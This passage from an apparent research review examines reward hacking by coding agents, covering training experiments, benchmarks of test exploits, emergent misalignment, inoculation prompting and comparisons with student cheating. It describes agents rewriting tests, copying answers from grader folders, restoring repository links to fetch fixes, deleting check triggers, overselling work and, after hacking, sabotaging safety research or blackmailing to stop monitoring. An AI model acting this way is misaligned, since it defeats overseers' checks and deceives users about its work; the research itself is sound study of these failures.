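of tasks. On impossible tasks c is zero, and the share is simply g. Suppose a weak model has c = 0.4 and g = 0.2, while a strong one has c = 0.9 and g = 0.5. On solvable tasks, the weak model games 12 per cent and the strong one 5 per cent. On impossible tasks, the figures are 20 and 50 per cent. Both kinds of study could therefore be right about the same two models. Gabor and colleagues make a related point about the decline they found, which may mean only that gaming has moved to harder tasks than those in their benchmark.

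The same reasoning helps explain why two studies disagree about difficulty. Gui saw more attempts on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Gui's tasks had honest solutions, so agents could finish the easy ones without searching. No task in ImpossibleBench has an honest solution, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs less time to understand an easy task well enough to cheat on it.

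The formula leaves out shortcuts that agents take without needing them, and Opus 4.8 apparently took many. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Models used them at rates from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score had barely changed when Jain blocked access to known fixes. Reminding models to produce valid results lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points.

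How often a model games its tests depends on the benchmark. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent gamed a set of competition maths problems, but judges flagged most runs on a test of how well models call software functions. The models also differed in how they gamed tests. In three of the four cases involving GPT models, the agent repeated the same experiment with different random starting points and reported the best result.

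More capable models can carry out more elaborate tricks, such as the table of compiled programs, but the evidence doesn't show that they always use them more often. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Luo and colleagues found no violations in Astra's SWE-bench Pro passes. Developers also change how they train a model as they make it more capable, so comparing successive releases can't separate the effects of training and capability.

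## What does training add to the incentive to pass the tests?

To find out whether training makes a model more likely to game its tests, researchers can keep the tasks the same and change the model or its training. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate because it can reward exploits that pass the tests.

### How a passing attempt becomes a habit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small training environment from the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player combines a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Here is a simplified version of the two files that the model receives and can change.

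```python
# solution.py
nums = [3, 5, 7]
target = 22
expr = None          # a correct answer is "3 * 5 + 7"

# test.py
def verify():
    return eval(expr) == target and uses_each_once(expr, nums)
```

The model can solve the puzzle. It can also change the target to 15 and write `3 + 5 + 7`, or rewrite `verify` so that it always returns true. Training works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same puzzle. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
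2. The training program runs the test on each answer and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. It compares each reward with the average for that puzzle.
4. It adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the above-average answers become more likely and the below-average ones less likely.
5. It moves on to other puzzles and repeats the process many times.

Khalifa and colleagues also calculate a "true reward", which is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. They use it to count hacks, which are answers that pass the test without solving the puzzle, but not in training. In step 4, a hack therefore counts as much as a correct answer.

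A simplified calculation shows how quickly an exploit can take over. Suppose that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. If the exploit passes with probability s_e and honest work with probability s_h, then after n rounds

exploits / honest attempts = (starting ratio) × (s_e / s_h)ⁿ.

If a model tries the exploit in 2 per cent of its attempts and always passes with it, while its honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, exploits rise to 6 per cent of attempts after one round of training, 43 per cent after three and 89 per cent after five. Real training is more gradual, and honest attempts also improve, which slows the exploit's spread. The exploit's share stays the same if honest attempts pass just as often, and training has nothing to strengthen if the model never tries the exploit.

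GenProg also keeps what scores well, but only as a patch to one program. On the next program, it makes the same kinds of random edits, however often deleting code has worked before. Prophet learned which patches to try first, but from patches written by people, not from its own successes. A trained model carries the changes from step 4 into every later task, including tasks that nobody tests.

### Where the first exploit comes from

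Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight freely available models, each with up to about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have used the same exploits.

The team then added a common preparatory step, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. Filtering by test results could not remove these hacks because they had passed.

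After this preparation, most of the models that had resisted began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking more than 96 per cent of the time. Fewer than 200 bad examples had been enough to introduce hacking that training could then strengthen. But Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes similar trouble getting models to hack without examples. The group wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions, and then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak test had missed.

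The group then fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent, and Qwen under 5 per cent. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them more readily. EleutherAI suspects this is also why the Qwen models were slow to learn hacking by reinforcement learning.

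Earlier training may already have encouraged or suppressed hacking in *Qwen 3* and *GPT-OSS*. Both came out in 2025, and *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) warns that by then most major developers were using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The paper's own experiments therefore use models from late 2024.

Commercial training environments are far larger, and nobody knows all their exploits in advance. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents found new ones while training on bugs from real projects. A project's history can contain the developers' fix, so the team removed the later history and the link to the online copy on GitHub. In the later stages of training, agents began to restore the link, download the project again or fetch its files with other tools.

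The team then blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for network access, and told the agent why. In training runs without this rule, the agent learned to retrieve the answers as it became more capable. In runs with the rule, it learned to work longer, going from an average of 50 turns per task to 130, and the team found almost no hacking when they read its attempts. This fits the simple model, since an exploit that never succeeds earns no reward. But the comparison doesn't separate growing skill from a growing habit, because a model late in training has more of both. It also doesn't show what the agent would do if the rule were removed.

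Other developers report the same struggle. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes checking the environments before training and still having to make 305 fixes to 114 of them during the run. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks, so 305 is not a count of exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, so it installed a newer version and read the code. This kind of exploit is hard to forbid because installing software is a normal part of the job.

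### The same tasks with different training

For the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 the same tasks, such as searching server logs, preparing data and speeding up a program. All the tasks had honest solutions. One task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 noticed a folder that belonged to the grader, found the finished list there and copied it in two commands.

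Two DeepSeek models built on the same base model give the clearest comparison. After initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The table shows this pair and some of the other models. The harder versions offer the same exploits but have more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks.

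| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The gap between the DeepSeek models is too large to be chance. Judging by the confidence intervals, one model produced about two exploits and the other about 38 in some 275 scored runs. However, the breakdown by type of task looks unreliable, because it gives V3 rates as low as 0.4 per cent, and even one exploit among the roughly 60 scored steps of each type would be more than 1 per cent.

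Even the overall gap doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused R1-Zero to cheat. R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the example answers that V3 learned from, which may have discouraged shortcuts. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in all their training after the base model, and calls the result strong evidence of an association.

The comparisons within other companies are weaker still, because the models differ in more ways. Thaman counts Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less dominated by reinforcement learning than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Sonnet 4.5 is newer. It is at least as plausible that Anthropic had found ways to train with reinforcement learning without encouraging exploits. If so, Sonnet 4.5's low exploit rate would be due more to how Anthropic used reinforcement learning than to how much it used.

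The harder versions raised the exploit rate for every model in the table. The median honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12, so the exploit saved more work. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8 per cent. Chance could explain that rise in a single model, but not the same pattern across the whole group. A model that never cheats on easy tasks may therefore still have some tendency to cheat.

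Removing opportunities to exploit the tests also greatly reduced exploits. Thaman protected the files used for grading, checked each step, randomised intermediate results and restricted what agents could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Whatever tendency to exploit the tests training had added to these models, it had little effect once the known shortcuts were blocked.

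### Does the model follow the grader or the user?

A model that has learned a few exploits may repeat them in familiar situations, or it may have learned more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

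They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about matters of coding style. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

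gap = P(comprehension | grader prefers it, users don't) − P(comprehension | users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the user's. The documents need to describe both the grader's and the user's preferences, because a helpful model that reads only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test and choose the answer that makes it look good.

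Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of o3 from a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. The gaps changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to authorities in general.

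In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the coding task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
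|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why these models also followed the grader's preference about loops.

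This is the best evidence so far that training on test results can create a general interest in the grader. But the trend over time comes from one training run, and the snapshots were not OpenAI's released o3. The training on documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. The much smaller effect on Kimi K2.5 suggests that the result depends on the model or on how thoroughly it learned to hack.

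### When the habit spreads beyond coding

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. The researchers trained models in exploitable coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training. Once the models had learned to hack, some also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors or pretended to share their developers' goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

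According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), after further training on ordinary conversations the models behaved well in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 per cent of the misbehaviour remained in tests where they acted as agents.

Inoculation prompting, a change to the training prompt, worked better. The developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, and leaves this instruction out afterwards. The model still learns to hack, but the hack follows the instructions instead of violating them. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

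Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used the 103 contest problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are wrong, so hacking was the only way to earn the reward. The prompt hinted at the available exploits, including hardcoding and ending the program before the tests ran. The model became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for a legal violation, only in runs where it learned to hack. When the training prompt included the statement that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model hacked but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that never learned to hack.

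The reward and the exploits were the same with and without that sentence, so the reward alone can't explain why the habit spread. But the benefit may depend on the model or the setup. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

Dubiński and colleagues found another weakness. The suppressed behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Removing the instruction greatly reduced its harmful answers to unrelated questions, but those answers came back under harmless instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking". In another experiment, with a different instruction and unwanted behaviour, even the opposite of the training prompt could bring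 the behaviour back.

These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, and none of them involved gaming tests. The difference matters because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, usually including its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate both conditions:

- They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the examples came from GPT-4.1 itself, the training prompt later produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when they came from another model.
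- They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers. The rate was 3.1 per cent when the examples included reasoning, compared with 18.4 per cent in an earlier version of the experiment without it.

The weakness is therefore probably smaller in real training than in their main experiments, but it may not disappear. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later found the same pattern in another version of the method, where reminders of the training prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. Some triggers may be predictable, because *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest ones put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produces.

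### Coding agents in real use

Once training is over, test results no longer change the model, but any habit it left might still show up in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce looked for two such behaviours in about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff. The first was "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens tests or reviews without permission, and the second was "overselling", where it describes its work as more complete or better checked than it is.

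Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions using detailed written rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every case Opus 5 had rated severe. A case counted as severe only if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code being deployed. The sample sizes come from another copy of Transluce's post.

| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
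| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce's rate of around 2 per cent for each behaviour applies only to SWE-chat. Across all sessions, each rate is about 1 per cent. Nearly half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from a single user with unusually detailed rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Agents in sessions without tests or reviews had no checks to evade.

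In one session, an automatic check stopped an agent from editing code it was only supposed to coordinate, and the agent deleted the trigger for the check. Another agent turned off type checking for the test files in two folders instead of fixing the type errors. Agents often called such steps pragmatic, especially when they considered the change small.

This might be a habit from training, but the study can't show that it is. An agent in a real session still has a task to finish, and skipping a check lets it finish sooner. Users also gave different models different tasks, so Transluce warns against comparing the models. Researchers would have to give the same sessions to differently trained versions of one model to link the behaviour to training.

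### Imitation, reward or permission?

There are at least three explanations for why a trained model games its tests, and they lead to different predictions about what would change its behaviour.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model imitates cheating in its training text | Which examples it has read |
| The model pursues reward | What it believes the grader rewards |
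| The model thinks the shortcut is allowed | What the instructions permit |

There is good evidence that models can start hacking by imitating examples. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a few examples determined whether most models learned to hack, and may have determined how. Qwen2.5-7B, which was shown o4-mini's hacks, nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which wasn't, always changed the target. Because these are different models, the examples may not be the only reason their hacks differed. Qwen2.5-3B also shows that a model can learn to hack without direct examples, although its original training data may have included text about cheating.

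A belief that shortcuts are allowed would explain why GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on ImpossibleBench's contest problems when told to stop and report flawed tests. It would also fit the reasons models give. Of the exploit episodes where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, 72 per cent included an explicit reason for the exploit, and many presented it as normal problem-solving. One model reasoned that looking in the grader's folder first would be more efficient than searching hundreds of megabytes of logs. The instructions in Thaman's benchmark didn't mention cheating or forbid reading the folder.

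But permission can't explain every case. GPT-5 still passed more than half of ImpossibleBench's altered SWE-bench tasks under the strict instructions. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, chosen for its clarity, the late o3 snapshot called its plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out, having just promised not to use the tool. Pursuit of reward explains these cases better, and it is the only one of the three explanations that directly predicts the large effect of changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

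A model's written account of its own behaviour is weak evidence for any of these explanations. In the other 28 per cent of Thaman's exploit episodes, the models gave no reason. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of thinking about a grader, though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

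Jose and Stastny show that a model's stated opinions can be misleading too. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The models then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after learning to hack, they behaved worse than models that had learned to hack without training on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If they had really come to see hacking as acceptable, learning to hack should have done as little harm as it did with the inoculation prompt.

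## Which gaming behaviours come from incentives and which are specific to learned models?

The training experiments change the model and keep its tasks the same. Comparing agents with students and older repair tools shows how very different writers of code behave when they all succeed by passing tests. GenProg is especially informative because it has no concept of a grader, no wish to please anyone and no memory of earlier programs. If it games its tests in some way, that behaviour can't depend on any of these things.

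This gives a rule for sorting behaviours by who shows them, where "search tools" means repair tools without a language model:

- If students, search tools and agents all show a behaviour, it needs only selection on tests, in which something tries many programs and keeps one that passes.
- If students and agents show it but search tools don't, it needs some model of the grader, such as an idea of what the grader checks.
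- If only agents show it, it may be specific to learned models.

The rule identifies what a behaviour needs, not what caused it in a particular case. An agent may hardcode an answer because of its training, even though an untrained tool can end up doing the same. The comparison affects how much the agent's behaviour proves. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a special cause, given the behaviour = prior odds × P(behaviour | special cause) / P(behaviour | selection alone).

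If search tools behave the same way, selection alone makes the behaviour fairly likely, so the last ratio may be close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The ratio can be large if only agents show the behaviour. But researchers may have missed it in the other groups, so this is the least reliable part of the rule.

### Nine behaviours compared

| Behaviour | Students | Search tools | Agents | What it seems to need |
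|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection on tests |
| Hardcoding | Yes | If the tool can write constants | Yes | Selection on tests |
| Deleted functionality | Not reported | Very often | Occasionally | Selection, and existing code to delete |
| Grader tampering | Rarely, except with AI graders | Yes, by accident | Yes | Selection and access, or knowledge of the grader |
| Evading a required method | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Knowing the requirement |
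| Retrieving answers | Yes | No | Yes | An idea of where answers might be |
| False reports of success | Likely | Not applicable | Yes | Language and an audience |
| Gaming with no reward in sight | Possibly, from habit | No | Yes | Something learned earlier |
| Spread to other misconduct | Unclear | No | Some trained models | Possibly specific to learned models |

Narrow code is the clearest case, because students and search tools both overfitted on the same assignments at Davis. Deleting functionality doesn't fit any part of the rule, since search tools and agents do it but students apparently don't. This is probably because students usually start with an empty file and have nothing to delete. Agents and search tools work on existing programs, where removing a failing feature may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

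### Tampering by accident and on the first try

Grader tampering can arise without any intent to cheat, although it seems to need intent more than other gaming behaviours do. GenProg, which repairs programs by evolutionary search, produced a program that deleted the correct answers. Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution (replication, variation and differences in fitness), none of which involves understanding how fitness is measured.

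Search tools make up for this lack of understanding with a large number of attempts. Suppose one random edit in 10,000 tampers successfully. A search with 20,000 independent candidates then has an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance is 2 per cent for 211 submissions, the most any student made for one task in the logs mentioned earlier, and 0.1 per cent for an agent with ten submissions.

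Blind luck therefore can't explain an agent that tampers within a few attempts. Either the selection happened earlier, during training, or the agent can work out how the grader works. Tampering in general needs only selection and access, but tampering quickly needs knowledge of how the grader works, which the Lübeck students who injected a grade had and o3 quickly acquired in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

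### Requirements that a search tool never receives

Selecting programs by their test results is enough to produce code that ignores an untested requirement. A search tool is never told that its user wants recursion or a reusable library, so it can violate that requirement only by accident. To evade it deliberately, an author must know about the requirement and expect that nobody will check. Students and agents do this and search tools don't, so by the rule it needs a model of the grader, but search tools also lack any knowledge of the requirement.

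It is often hard to tell which of these an agent has done. For example, Ma and colleagues' agents may have bypassed their libraries because they expected nobody to look, or they may just have worked on whatever the tests measured.

Random edits are very unlikely to produce searches like those Gui observed, because retrieving an answer requires the idea that one already exists somewhere. But looking for existing answers isn't specific to AI, since students copied homework long before coding agents existed.

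Search tools also have no opportunity to give false reports, because they output a patch and can't describe it. The autograder studies offer little evidence on whether students give them, since most courses collected students' code without asking what they had done. Experiments in which people lie for money suggest that students would sometimes give false reports too.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) describe agents whose code contained a hack that their written reasoning left out or presented as legitimate. The model could recognise such methods as reward hacks, but it rationalised them when judging its own actions. Researchers who study academic cheating call a similar habit neutralisation. Students justify what they did, for example by saying that everyone else does it, yet most still judge their own past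 cheating negatively.

### Stakes and the risk of getting caught

The groups also differ in what they stand to gain and whether they expect anyone to notice, and either factor could explain what looks like a difference in character. Economists have tested these factors in people with a game in which a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. Researchers can't prove that any particular report is a lie, but they can compare a group's reports with the results expected from honest reporting.

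Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used this game or similar ones, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. They put the results on a common scale. If a die pays $1 per dot, an honest group earns $3.50 per roll on average and a group that always reports a six earns $6. For average earnings between these amounts, the score is

(average earnings − 3.50) / (6 − 3.50),

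so honesty scores 0 and maximum lying scores 1. The average across the studies was 0.234, which corresponds to about $4.08 per roll. People gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A search tool that kept the best-paying report would score 1.

Raising the stakes made very little difference. The most people could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar changed the score by at most 0.005 in either direction. The low value of each exercise in Lübeck is therefore weak evidence that students would have gamed far more for a bigger reward. However, the studies don't cover stakes as high as passing a degree.

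Observation had a clearer effect. In one of their own experiments, Abeler and colleagues had a computer make the random draw so they could later compare it with the report. People lied less, even though the experimenters couldn't tell who had made which report. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Kratzke's students might have tried fewer tricks if they had known their drafts were being logged.

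AI models can also react to stakes and detection, but they differ in how. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest supplier overall charged $2,800. Ten of the models always complied when the rule was worded as a command with no mention of a penalty.

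The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4 31B. Five other models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare the fall with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. In both cases, the fine may have made breaking the rule seem acceptable for a price.

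The purchasing task involved no tests, so these rates don't measure how often the same models game them. But the models behaved very differently under identical instructions and incentives, so a behaviour seen in one model may be specific to that model rather than typical of learned models in general.

### How closely has anyone looked?

Researchers have examined agents much more thoroughly than students. If a behaviour occurs once in every 1,000 pieces of work, the probability that n randomly chosen pieces contain no example is 0.999ⁿ. That probability is 55 per cent for 600 pieces, about as many as Kratzke read, but only 2 per cent for the 3,810 agent runs that Luo and colleagues examined.

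Kratzke's selective sampling probably improved the chance of finding tricks that look suspicious, but did little to help find others. Researchers also usually have a log of every command an agent runs, while a student's submission doesn't show who helped or which websites were open. The list of behaviours found only in agents is therefore probably too long. This is less of a problem for search-based repair tools, because researchers can rerun them and inspect each patch.

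A better test would give all three groups the same files, number of attempts and rules. The Davis experiment came closest, but its students and tools had different information.

### The same dishonest instructions for people and machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and language models the same instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to report ten die rolls, with higher reports earning the writers more money. Some instructions amounted to a request to cheat as much as possible. Several language models and another 975 people, who could earn money by following the instructions, then carried them out. A second experiment used a tax return on which under-reporting took money from the Red Cross.

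| Task | People who fully cheated when asked | Models that fully cheated when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | About 25–40% | – |
| Tax return | – | About 60% |
| Die rolls | – | About 95% |

Immediate incentives can't explain this gap, because the people had a financial reason to comply and the models had none. Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to the moral discomfort people feel when they cheat. The result may not hold for current AI, since all four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2024 or earlier.

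The experiment also measured obedience to a dishonest user, which is different from gaming a test against the user's wishes. An agent that follows every instruction would cheat in the die game when asked, but would leave the tests alone if told to. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had less effect than an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. Like GPT-5's results on altered contest problems, this suggests that models often rely on their instructions to determine what is allowed.

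The incentives of the person giving the instructions also matter. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When people instead instructed a machine using a dial that ranged from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Every other setting, however mild, counted as a request to cheat, so the result overstates how many people wanted outright lies. But the dial let people ask for profit without saying how to get it. A developer who tells an agent only to make the tests pass does something similar, whether or not they want it to cheat.

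### Is training reward just another incentive?

A critic could object that the distinction between incentives and learned models is false. If a model games its tests because training rewarded it for passing, the cause is still an incentive.

The objection is right about where the behaviour comes from, but present and past incentives have different effects. A present incentive is what an author gains from passing this test, and it changes as soon as the task or the rules do. A past incentive has already altered the author, so its effect can remain after the reward has gone. GenProg has no memory, so it responds only to present incentives.

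Training can make a model more inclined to game tests, but its current situation determines whether it is able to. Researchers can separate these two influences by changing one and holding the other constant. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero varied the training, and blocking access to the grader's files varied the opportunity.

This distinction helps explain gaming that earns no reward. In *BAITBENCH*, judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs by seven agents as reward hacking, and the agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. The agents could raise their scores, but those scores were no longer used to train them. A search tool also raises its score without a reward, because its designers built it to do only that. An agent has instructions and can recognise that a result is invalid, so it must have learned or inferred the goal of maximising the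 score.

People also carry over habits that were rewarded earlier. The Conversation's *College cheating crisis started long before AI chatbots* cites a large national study in which 51 per cent of American high school students admitted cheating during a test, and argues that some arrive at college used to cheating. *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating* (Carrell, Malmstrom and West, 2008) surveyed 2,060 graduates of the three main US military academies, of whom 52.6 per cent said they had cheated in high school but only 16.7 per cent said they had at the academy.

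The academies taught students about honour and could expel them for cheating. Since both figures describe the same people, the fall suggests that current incentives can override much of an old habit. The size of the fall is uncertain because expelled students couldn't take part in a survey of graduates, fewer than half of those contacted replied, and officers might find it more embarrassing to admit cheating at the academy than at school.

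Habits formed by past rewards are therefore not specific to AI, though training can produce them faster and make them stronger. In practice, a model's habit affects more work than one student's does, because every copy that the developer deploys has it.

### Does gaming make people worse in other ways?

The spread from gaming tests to sabotage or deception is the behaviour most likely to be specific to learned models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found it in models that had learned to hack their training tasks. Search-based repair tools only produce patches, so they have no other behaviour for gaming to spread to.

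Evidence about people is harder to interpret. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die game predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. This doesn't show that cheating in one place makes a person more likely to cheat elsewhere, because some people may just be less honest than others in many situations.

Experiments on models can show this spread because researchers can train copies of one model differently and compare them. Nobody could ethically reward students for months of cheating and then check whether they turned to fraud, so the table's entry for students is "unclear" rather than "no". Incentives alone still don't explain the spread in models well, because inoculation prompting reduced it in Jose and Stastny's experiment without changing the reward.

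### When people see others cheat

Someone with little to gain may still game a test out of habit or because others have. In *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture*, Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2022) combined studies of how much students cheat and how much they think their peers do. The correlation was 0.37, so differences in perceived peer cheating account for about 14 per cent of the variation in students' own cheating (0.37² ≈ 0.14).

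The causation behind this correlation could run in either direction, since students who cheat may assume that everyone does. The correlation is also less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests, because the researchers removed outlying results until the remaining studies agreed more closely, which reduced the sample from 77,871 students to 24,181.

Carrell and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of peers from that of shared circumstances. They estimate that each additional cheater at an academy led to between 0.61 and 0.75 further cheaters. If each of those influences others in the same way, one initial cheater produces a total of

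1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b)

cheaters, where b is the number that each one adds. This gives between 2.6 and 4, and Carrell and colleagues put the total at about three. They regard it as an upper limit that a group would reach only after the influence had fully spread.

Experiments with strangers show weaker effects. When Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' estimates of how common lying was by more than 20 percentage points, the participants didn't lie more. Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, told people in groups of ten what the others had reported in a dice game. Lying rose only slightly on average, and the rise could have been due to chance.

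The average may hide opposite reactions. Among people who underestimated how much others lied, Rauhut puts the share of liars at 25.6 per cent with this information and 12.7 per cent without it. Among those who overestimated it, he puts the share at 21.8 per cent with the information and 56.3 per cent without. These comparisons aren't fully randomised, because Rauhut sorted people by beliefs that the information could change.

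Talking with others may increase lying more than knowing what they did. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig found in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* that people lied considerably more when they decided as members of a group, mainly because they could communicate.

### When agents see a teammate cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) looked for the same effect in AI agents. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench's altered contest problems and were told to stop and explain rather than cheat. The models' weights stayed fixed, so passing the tests could not train them to cheat.

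GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Other copies worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

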